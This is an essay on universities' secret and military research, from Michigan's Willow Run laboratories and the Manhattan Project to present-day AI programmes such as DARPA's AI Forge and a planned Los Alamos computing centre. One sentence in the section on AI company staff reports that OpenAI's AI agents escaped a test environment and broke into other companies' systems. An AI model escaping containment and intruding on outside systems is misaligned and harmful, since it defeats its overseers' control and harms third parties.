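Michigan's contract laboratory shows how secret work off campus operated over a quarter of a century. During the war the university held more than thirty classified contracts, and faculty did the work in their campus laboratories, including research on radar jamming and a new process for making the explosive RDX. In 1946 the university moved its military research to Willow Run airport, about fifteen miles from the centre of Ann Arbor, where Ford had built bombers. The government sold the university the plant for one dollar on the understanding that it would be used for defence research.

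The Willow Run Laboratories belonged to the university but worked only for military sponsors, and most of their work was secret. They helped develop BOMARC, an anti-aircraft missile, and acoustic, optical and infrared devices for finding people on a battlefield or in a jungle. About half the early staff had doctorates, but the university kept them off its faculty to complete the laboratories' separation from the rest of the university.

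Michigan did keep some oversight. A committee of university officials had security clearances to review the laboratories' contracts and results, so, unlike at California in 1943, some of the university's own officials knew what work the university was running.

They still found it hard to say why a university should operate Willow Run. The director complained in 1949 that it contributed nothing to education. Faculty took no interest in such applied work, morale was low and staff kept leaving. In the 1950s an advisory committee of science and engineering professors considered whether the university should take on projects its faculty would not normally choose, or hire skilled people who would never teach. The committee could not "agree on any basic justification" for the weapons work. It considered cutting ties with Willow Run but decided that the money was too good to lose. The BOMARC contract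 was worth $9 million in 1956. Project Michigan, on battlefield surveillance, brought in $9 million in 1959 alone and a total of $28 million by 1963.

The committee recommended closer links instead. A few Willow Run scientists received joint appointments, and the university set aside $250,000 from Project Michigan, about 5 per cent of the contract, for faculty who wanted to do basic research with some possible use in surveillance. Physicists, engineers, psychologists, psychiatrists and philosophers applied. The psychologists presented their studies of stress and group problem-solving as research on the overloaded operators of surveillance systems, and the philosophers adapted their theories of logic. Defence officials saw this so often that they called it "painting projects blue".

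The university's president, Harlan Hatcher, told the public that a $10 million observatory in Hawaii would study space vehicles in flight. But Willow Run staff told the student newspaper that everyone knew it was for tracking ballistic missiles, and that its peaceful uses were a favourite joke.

In 1965, faculty unease led to a five-year investigation. Meanwhile, Willow Run's specialists in acoustics and seismic sensing developed equipment that American forces used to detect guerrillas in Vietnam, and some travelled to Vietnam and Thailand to help. In 1968 the faculty senate and the regents approved new rules for sponsored research. The university would accept no contract whose "specific purpose" was to kill or incapacitate people. It would also refuse contracts that required a sponsor's approval before publication, unless the research would contribute significantly to knowledge.

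Whether a project broke the rule on killing depended on how people described it, and a contract for a better infrared sensor could arguably pass. The publication rule was easier to apply, because a reader can see from the contract whether the sponsor has to approve papers. Rohde writes that Willow Run's contracts did not meet the new standard, but the regents did not end the university's connection with the laboratories until 1972.

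After the closure, the laboratories continued to do military research as an independent nonprofit, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan. Rohde argues that the closure harmed neither Michigan's standing nor the country's security, but the country may have lost little because the same people went on doing much the same work.

Other universities also separated from laboratories that did defence work. Columbia turned its Electronics Research Laboratories into an independent organisation, Riverside Research, in 1967. Stanford gave up the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and in 1973 MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles. All three laboratories kept their defence customers. Rohde adds Cornell and Chicago, and concludes that American universities withdrew from such arrangements over fifty years ago. This is too sweeping, because MIT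 kept Lincoln Laboratory, and Killian found Johns Hopkins and California still running their laboratories in 1982.

### Whether the sponsors redirected science

Sponsors still influenced the open research that stayed on campus after secret work moved off it. By 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96 per cent of federal funds for campus research in the physical sciences and engineering, according to Rohde. By the mid-1960s three-quarters of new doctorates in physics were in nuclear or solid-state physics, the fields that national security agencies funded best, and some physicists dismissed cosmology as not real physics. Electrical engineers learned more about electromagnetic waves because the military wanted electronic warfare. Rohde cites the historian Paul Edwards, who argues that military sponsors only had to point scientists towards a general problem and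 did not need to direct projects in detail.

Killian sees the same period differently. He praises the Office of Naval Research for rebuilding graduate programmes after the war while respecting academic freedom and the admission of foreign students, and he credits it with principles that the National Science Foundation (NSF) later adopted. He thinks the military got more from universities by not interfering with them.

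Rohde's figures are good evidence that the money influenced what people studied, but weaker evidence that it did harm. The 96 per cent is a share of federal funds only. Nuclear physics was attracting students and donors to Lawrence's cyclotrons before the war, and solid-state physics produced the transistor. Nobody knows what physicists would have chosen if civilian agencies had paid them equally well.

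The closest comparison is the Phoenix Project, which the University of Michigan founded in 1948 as a memorial to its war dead, to study peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its founders refused federal money because they expected it to bring secrecy. By 1955 they had raised $7.4 million from alumni, charities and companies. The project supported new cancer treatments and the bubble chamber, a particle detector that won its inventor a Nobel Prize. Engineers from abroad could train on its reactor because nothing there was classified. The project showed that open nuclear research could do well without the military, although its seven years of fund-raising brought in less than Project Michigan did in 1959.

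Secrecy also reduced the civilian benefits that defenders of Willow Run cited. Its sensors could have detected oil spills, deforestation and diseased corn. When its staff tried to share the technology with environmental scientists on campus, the military sponsors stopped them.

The defenders also argued that the university owed the public help with national security, that an academic institution would do the work better than a profit-seeking company, and that Michigan, which ranked fifth among universities for defence contracts, would fall behind if it withdrew. National need was a strong argument in 1943, when the government had to assemble a weapons laboratory within months and the scientists it wanted worked at universities. It was much weaker by the 1960s, because the country may have needed battlefield sensors but did not need a university to manage the people who made them. Willow Run's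 leaders complained that their distance from campus made it hard to recruit good staff, which weakened one of the main reasons for having a university in charge.

### Michigan and Los Alamos

Michigan is now planning another large off-campus facility for secret research. The university and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced it in 2024 as an "AI research facility" (Gault, 2026, *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On*). The university now calls it a research computing center. It would cost $1.25 billion and stand in Ypsilanti Township, near Ann Arbor. According to Rohde, it would hold two separate computer centres, with 85 per cent of the planned space for Los Alamos and the rest, about 50,000 square feet, for Michigan's researchers. The university would have to provide $850 million, partly through financing, while Los Alamos would contribute $300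 million and the state $100 million.

Los Alamos would use its part of the computing center mainly for nuclear weapons research, much of it classified. Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of the laboratory, told the student newspaper that one computer would process "secret restricted data", Michigan News Source reports. Restricted Data is the legal category for secret nuclear information. A spokesperson said the work would also support the development of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons (Salem, 2026, *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research*). Only people with security clearances could use the classified computer, and the government would decide what they could publish. The rules for Michigan's side are less clear. Officials promise that faculty research will be distinct from the weapons studies, but in August 2026 Rohde could not establish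 how many researchers and students would have access or what they would work on.

She objects mainly that the university would know less about this facility than it knew about Willow Run. University officials concede that they will probably not know what Los Alamos does in its computing centre. Their position is roughly the same as Underhill's in 1943, except that they know the general purpose and their university is providing most of the money.

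She also expects the partnership to draw open research towards weapons. The two institutions have already hired Los Alamos scientists as joint faculty. An earlier Los Alamos grant of $15 million over five years pays Michigan researchers to model turbulent plasma, which is relevant to stars, fusion power and nuclear weapons. Fitch has described a "loop" in which spending on national security supports basic science and the results return to the weapons programme. The partnership could plausibly repeat what happened with Project Michigan, and this time an official of the sponsor has stated the intention openly.

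Rohde's financial argument is less convincing because it compares the cost of a facility that will take years to build with a single year of research spending. She writes that the $850 million will dwarf the university's investment in all its other research, which was $699 million in 2025. At that rate, Michigan would spend over $2 billion on other research between the start of construction and the planned opening.

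The university tells its critics that computer modelling is fundamentally different from making or testing weapons. *University of Michigan Mailer Promises Its Data Center Isn't Really a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) reports that the university's pamphlets promised residents the site would involve no weapons manufacturing, physical testing or storage of hazardous nuclear material. Officials also argue that the university's present computers are too limited for its research in medicine, energy and climate. The promises about manufacturing may reassure neighbours, but Rohde accepts that nobody will make weapons there. She objects to secret research that the university cannot oversee, which the pamphlets do not address.

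On 19 November 2026 the regents voted 7 to 1 to approve $785 million in construction costs. Work should begin in late 2027 and the facility should open in 2031. The township is worried about water, electricity and the link with nuclear weapons, and says it will sue, according to Samilton (2026), in *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township*. Los Alamos, the facility's main user, has not yet committed to paying its share. A spokesperson for the laboratory told Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*, that it had no further obligation to the university. The classified computing centre was not in the future budget plans of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that oversees Los Alamos.

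### AI Forge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the American military, has taken nearly the opposite approach. On 1 June 2026, DARPA and the NSF launched AI Forge, a programme that pays universities for open research on problems the military and intelligence agencies want solved. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists three areas: interpretability (making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people), control (keeping it within set limits) and robustness against deliberate attack.

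Most of this research aims to make systems more reliable rather than more powerful, so it is not capability work in the ordinary sense. But the distinction is not sharp, because DARPA expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by companies and government agencies, and an army can give more tasks to a system it trusts.

According to the request for information in DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the research challenges came from a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence, intelligence and other government bodies. Universities did not set the challenges, but their teams propose projects that fit them. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the programme and signs the subcontracts, and a Governing Council chooses the winners. Riverside Research was a Columbia laboratory until the university separated from it because of its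 military work, and it now distributes military research money to universities.

AI Forge's terms are much more open than those at Willow Run. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* states that projects must qualify as fundamental research, which American policy defines as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared. Teams should release their work under a permissive open-source licence. Each project lasts a year, and the first round capped budgets at $1.5 million. National laboratories may not take part.

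Even so, only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Other foreign researchers may join, even as technical leads. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents and receive approval before the team presents its proposal. DARPA also asked universities whether they could support classified research or handle controlled unclassified information, a lower category of protected government material. The current projects do not require classified work, but the answers give the agency a list of campuses that could do it.

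The published rules do not specify who makes the final decision on publishing a paper. DARPA's general terms for university research support broad and unrestricted dissemination, but they also require researchers to protect work of national importance against foreign influence. If the subcontracts follow those terms, the universities would normally decide what to publish. A clause requiring the sponsor's approval for publication would bring back the condition that Michigan, one of the 129 institutions in the forum, restricted in 1968.

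### The Genesis Mission and California's laboratories

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. He directed the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories into a single platform for research with AI. Universities can join as outside partners. The department has to vet people who want access to the platform and apply classification and export-control rules to what they use, but the order does not make the universities' campus work secret. Ownership and licensing depend on policies the department sets and on agreements with each partner, so a campus team's freedom to publish may vary with the data it has used. For example, a team that trains a model on restricted materials data may be unable to release the weights, while a team that works with public climate records should have little trouble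 publishing.

The University of California has dealt with this division for longer than any other university. It has helped to manage Los Alamos since 1943, now as part of a consortium, and it funds joint research between its campuses and the laboratories. Its manual's chapter on the *Performance of Classified Research* places classified work at Los Alamos, Livermore and an off-campus site of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, though much of the chapter is obsolete and under review. Another university policy, as summarised by Berkeley Lab, forbids excluding anyone from research because of citizenship, except in classified work at the Energy Department's laboratories. A foreign student can therefore work on a joint AI project while it stays unclassified on campus, but may be excluded if it moves to Livermore.

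AI Forge does not fit this scheme neatly. Six California campuses belong to its forum, and eligibility to lead a project depends on citizenship or residence, even though the research is unclassified. The university will have to find an exception, negotiate different terms or keep some of its faculty from leading projects.

### What the division leaves out

The University of New Mexico's *Classified Research Policy* allows faculty to do classified research only at a government contracting agency's facility, never on university property. Students therefore don't need a clearance to enter any campus laboratory. Rules like this protect the ability to teach from current research, publish theses and admit people from any country. They also benefit the sponsor, because secrets are easier to guard in a separate building with a cleared staff.

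A government could try to move university research on AI capabilities to secret sites off campus in the same way. It could do this for projects it funds, but a group with a few dozen chips and private money could decline the contract, and its members could join a company. In 1943, a physicist who refused to work for the government had nowhere else to build a bomb. AI researchers who accepted a contract would probably have to stop working with many of their foreign students and co-authors, and outside researchers could no longer check their methods for mistakes.

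The larger problem is that these rules sort research by secrecy and sponsor, not by how much damage the results could do. Government reviewers may examine a secret project closely, but the university can do so only if it insists on having its own cleared officials, as Michigan did at Willow Run and does not expect to do in Ypsilanti. Open research may get no review for misuse at all. The published steps for choosing AI Forge projects include a technical review, a pitch and a council vote, but no check on how the results could be misused. FlashAttention would have easily passed Michigan's 1968 rules, because its purpose was to speed up computation and no sponsor had to approve the paper.

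## How much say university scientists had over the bomb

People often defend joining dangerous research by saying that those who do the work gain a say in what happens to it. The Manhattan Project is a good test of this claim because its leading scientists were hard to replace and some had urged the government to start the project. Between late 1944 and August 1945, one scientist left the project, and others served on an official panel, wrote a report, signed petitions and answered a poll.

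### The scientific panel and the Franck Report

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee to advise him and President Truman on atomic energy. Its members included Vannevar Bush, the presidents of Harvard and MIT, and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised it as a Scientific Panel, and no other project scientists had comparable access.

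All four attended the meeting of 31 May. Gosling writes that over lunch the group discussed and rejected Lawrence's idea of demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a guide to the declassified documents, reports that those at the meeting also discussed the problem of "undesirable scientists". On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that historians believe Truman made the decision with Byrnes later that day.

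Compton briefed his Chicago staff about the committee on 2 June, apparently without telling them what it had advised. Seven of them, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard and Seaborg, finished a report nine days later. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, since foreign scientists knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium. It argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on a city would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It therefore recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If an agreement looked hopeless, the report favoured delaying even the demonstration, because other countries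 would start an arms race the morning after it.

They correctly expected those countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Compton forwarded the report to Stimson with a covering memo. Byers believes Compton meant to weaken the report's effect, and notes that he wrongly accused it of ignoring two considerations. In Burr's milder reading, Compton raised doubts about the report but urged Stimson to study it. The panel replied on 16 June in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems, although they had just given advice on one.

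There is little evidence that the panel changed anything important. It endorsed the military use that the Interim Committee had recommended two weeks earlier. It also wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and the committee agreed that Truman should inform Stalin. At Potsdam, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Groves later wrote, in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that the purpose of the committee was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to make an impression on the public and foreign leaders.

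A vote on the committee would not necessarily have helped the scientists. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, was a full member, and the plan did not change when he asked in late June for a preliminary warning to Japan.

### The petition and the poll

Szilard had already tried to reach two presidents. Roosevelt died before opening a letter Einstein had written on Szilard's behalf, and when Szilard tried to see Truman, he got only a meeting with Byrnes, who thought the bomb would make the Russians easier to manage. Szilard then turned to a petition. The 3 July version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. Szilard weakened the petition to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945),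 accepted that Truman might use the bomb if Japan refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms.

That source lists seventy names for Chicago. Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge as a young chemist, went through the originals in the National Archives decades later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts about 152 signers of three petitions: 67 at Chicago, at least 67 on an Oak Ridge version that asked for a demonstration, and 18 on another dated 13 July.

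The Army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because the petition hinted that a bomb was nearly ready. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it. Teller recalled him arguing that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure of that kind, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Oppenheimer had himself signed the panel's recommendation a few weeks earlier.

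Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels. On 19 July he gave Compton the petition in a sealed envelope addressed to the President. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the Army issued the order to drop the bombs. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad, and an assistant put it in the secret file. In a 1946 memo, which Gest reproduces, the War Department gave two reasons for not sending it on. It said that the proper authorities had already settled the question, and that the scientists had had "adequate opportunity" to express their views through the Scientific Panel, which was made up of four scientific leaders.

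Compton also asked for a poll at Chicago. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
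| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols added the first two lines together and told Groves that the scientists generally supported the present plans. Adding the second and third instead gives 72 per cent for a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. The wording allows both readings, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an army base or an empty bay. Either way, few chose the option closest to what the Army did. Section chiefs chose whom to ask, though about two-thirds of the academic staff outside the Argonne site and the patent division voted.

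### Why the dissent came from Chicago

By 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory had solved its main problems, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs. Byers quotes Richard Feynman ruefully admitting that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. Chicago's scientists had time to think about the postwar world, and they held seminars despite an Army order to meet only in twos and threes. Their free time was also a sign that they had little leverage, because the bombs would still have been ready in August if everyone at Chicago who signed the petition had stopped work in July.

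Compartmentalisation, which gave each worker only the information their task required, kept the protest small. Many employees did not know they were making a bomb, so nobody could ask them to sign a petition about it. Simpson, a young Chicago physicist, did not know at first that Franck and Szilard were discussing the same questions he was. The Franck Report circulated as a secret document in six copies, and censors inked out some of its sentences. Wellerstein estimates that fewer than a dozen people decided wartime policy.

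Leaving the project was no more effective. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, recalls in *Rotblat Account* that he asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He believed that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how their work would be used, and that those with doubts stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, expected it to save American lives, or feared for their careers.

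Rotblat may not have resigned entirely by choice. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) reports a biographer's argument that the British partly pushed him out, because a dispute over French scientists had made it awkward to have non-British citizens in their team. Either way, his resignation could not persuade anyone else, because nobody could explain it.

### The May-Johnson bill

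The Interim Committee also drafted a law for the postwar control of atomic energy, which became the May-Johnson bill. On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it. The bill proposed a powerful commission and set penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. Gosling reports that three of the four panel members, Lawrence, Fermi and (with some misgivings) Oppenheimer, found it acceptable. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge saw the bill as a plan to keep nuclear research under military control in peacetime.

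This time the scientists spoke publicly. The bill ended the near silence they had kept since August at the War Department's request, according to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis on the movement. By the end of October, people from every major project laboratory had met in Washington to found a national federation. Only six of the 23 delegates at its office that November were 35 or older, and the wartime laboratory leaders stayed away. The federation had only one secretary, but it had allies in the League of Women Voters and among trade unions, farmers and veterans, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

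Scientists "flooded" the House committee with protests, according to TIME's *The Atomic Age*. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and its opponents had the hearings moved to a new Senate committee under Brien McMahon, who sympathised with them. Truman quietly withdrew his support for the bill. McMahon's bill, which put civilians in charge of atomic energy, became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

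The victory was partial. Late amendments added severe penalties for spreading nuclear secrets and gave the military more influence. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied Congress, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. International control, which the scientists wanted most, failed at the United Nations. Some of the scientists later had trouble getting security clearances, and by 1950 the movement had largely collapsed.

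The scientists' campaign over the bill in Congress still achieved far more than the petition. They could talk to reporters and voters, they had an organisation, and many members of Congress could delay a bill. In July 1945 they would have had to persuade one president to overturn a settled plan within three weeks, through officers who opposed them. Their war work did give them influence, because people wanted to hear from those who had built the bomb, but they could use it only once they were free to speak, and by then the decision to use the bomb had been made.

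### AI company staff and university researchers

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing such research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signers on the first day, and the number later passed 1,300.

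Szilard's signers were mostly junior staff who opposed their superiors. The 2026 signers include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their statement also asks for less, calling for the means to slow down later rather than a halt now. Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* compares today's AI researchers with wartime scientists who saw the danger but lacked the power to set limits. The comparison may fit an ordinary engineer, but it understates Amodei's responsibility.

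In March 2023, university researchers including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. No leading company did. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its own model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, according to remarks by its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is the best evidence that company insiders have more influence than university researchers, because insiders learn of dangers early and their leaders can halt a training run.

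The case for outsiders is that they have influenced legislation. In 1945, laboratory leaders with access to government accepted the May-Johnson bill, but younger scientists without that access helped defeat it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and turned to a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. They recommended more disclosure by developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the law he signed in 2025 contains all three. It is also harder to accuse professors of writing rules to benefit their own companies, and few have signed the kind of confidentiality agreement that thirteen current and former company employees complained about in a 2024 letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covers the letter.

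Insiders probably have more influence over a company's immediate decisions, if its leaders are willing to listen, while independent academics may have more influence over the law. But the scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill had inside knowledge as well as freedom to speak. Most university AI researchers are free to speak but lack inside knowledge, because the companies publish little about their best systems. A professor who joins a secret AI project to gain influence would learn more about the dangers but might lose the right to tell a legislature about them.

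## Withholding results by agreement among scientists

In 1940, physicists largely controlled what outsiders could read about fission, although they had almost no influence over the use of the bomb five years later. No law required them to withhold results. Their first attempt to do so, in 1939, collapsed in less than three weeks. The second kept American fission research out of the journals from the summer of 1940 until after the war.

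### The attempt of 1939

Leo Szilard wanted an agreement of this kind before fission was discovered. In 1935, while living in England, he proposed that nuclear physicists there, in America and in one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart, drawing on letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*, reports that British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought Szilard's idea of a chain reaction unworkable, which it was in the form he then had in mind. Some also suspected that he was after money, because he had taken out a patent.

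When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep the Columbia work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

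On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, a Nobel laureate in Paris whose group he rightly believed was working on fission. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if the New York physicists decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

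The Columbia groups had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller urged Fermi to withhold the papers. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When he heard about the French note, he decided there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to do the same, since otherwise they would know his results and he would not know theirs. The two men put the question to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, who took some time to consider it.

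Szilard's friends used that time to recruit supporters. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban's, cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to the journals as usual, the journals would delay printing until the danger was clearer, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible or that secrecy would work, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

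The French called the plan reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work. Szilard cabled back that this work concerned only delayed neutrons, the few that emerge seconds after fission, and revealed nothing sensitive. Joliot replied that he would publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, though the true figure is about 2.5. By then Pegram had decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers appeared too.

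Joliot's group refused for several reasons. They expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and they needed to publish first to raise money for it. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees peripheral to the Columbia department. They also doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have been more persuasive.

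Their second paper had consequences within weeks. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the scheme came "within an inch of success" and failed disastrously. That seems too generous, because the scheme would at best have hidden one number. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of a bomb was already common knowledge in 1939, although most physicists expected the next generation to build one.

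### The papers held back in 1940

The outbreak of war in September 1939 stopped publication on fission in Britain, France and Germany, but American physicists kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* long calculations for a uranium-graphite reactor, which he thought had a strong chance of working, and asked the editor, John Tate, to delay printing them. Tate accepted the paper in April but held it back. In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson to withhold his doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium, although it was already in proof.

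The government took almost no part. At a meeting of the Uranium Committee that month, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as much as they thought necessary. Szilard used this to make a private initiative look official. In May he told Tate that the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, had asked him to delay his papers.

Fermi and Anderson had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether graphite could serve as a moderator. They found very little absorption. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, changed his mind and asked Fermi to withhold it.

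In late May, Szilard received Louis Turner's paper on making element 94 from uranium-238. Turner thought it too speculative to do any harm, but left that for others to judge. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, hinted at an official effort to withhold such work, and persuaded Turner to ask the *Physical Review* for a delay.

Then, on 15 June, the journal published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reporting the discovery of neptunium, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. They had not connected their work on new elements with the fission problem, so they did not think to withhold it. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Even authors who are willing to cooperate will not withhold a result if they do not recognise its danger, and the remedy was to have someone else read papers before publication.

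### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had heard the case for secrecy from Szilard and Eugene Wigner, proposed that remedy at a meeting of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates the proposal to April 1940 and the committee to a little later that spring. Weart places Breit's initiative around the beginning of June. NIST, in its history of the Bureau of Standards, says only that effective control came after Germany began invading Denmark and Norway on 9 April. These accounts are consistent if Breit made the proposal in April and began writing to editors in June. The neptunium letter shows that the screening still had gaps in mid-June.

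Smyth describes a Reference Committee that covered every field of possible military interest, chaired by the Princeton mathematician Luther Eisenhart. Breit led its uranium subcommittee, which also included Pegram, Wigner, Briggs, Harold Urey and Jesse Beams. When an editor was unsure about a paper, he sent it to Breit, who circulated it by post, collected opinions and told the editor whether to print it. Journals published the papers judged harmless. According to Weart, the physicists had imposed total censorship on American fission research within weeks.

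Breit's memories, given by telephone to Weart (1975) in *Gregory Breit*, show how informal this was. He recalled Frank Jewett as the main committee's chairman, whereas Smyth names Eisenhart. His own subcommittee officially dealt with isotopes, because he did not want to mention uranium. Its readers were people he and his colleagues trusted, and they had no official clearance. Prejudice kept out Szilard, who had argued for secrecy since 1935. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, was nearly kept out too, because somebody senior doubted his loyalty.

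Several features of American physics made the system workable. Nearly all important physics papers in the country passed through Tate's office, so one cooperative editor could stop most of them. An author who submitted a paper and then withheld it still had a dated record of the discovery. To establish the date of a corrected page in his reactor paper, Szilard mailed himself a photocopy, postmarked 21 February 1940. Trusted colleagues could still read the withheld papers, so the work did not stop for lack of information. Breit also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear in print, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

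Szilard saw that this would not satisfy everybody. He wrote to Briggs that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should not have to give up publication without compensation, and suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. Briggs's committee did not act on the suggestion.

The promise of credit was kept. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) draws on letters found at the American Physical Society. In March 1946 Tate listed eighteen withheld letters and articles that he planned to print. He consulted Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the project's declassification committee. Tolman advised that an article belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor was legally required to consult anyone, though a prudent editor would seek advice because of the Espionage Act. The April issue carried two papers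 on the discovery of element 94 that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted in January and March 1941. The five-year delay did no visible harm to the careers of Seaborg and McMillan, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. They had spent most of those years on war work, among colleagues who knew what they had done.

The voluntary system held up in large part because it had to work on its own for only perhaps eighteen months. After that, most people who could have written a dangerous paper worked for the government under its secrecy rules. Smyth congratulated American scientists on their complete cooperation, but he added that war work soon absorbed most physicists and reduced the flow of papers to Breit practically to nothing.

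### Whether the silence misled Germany

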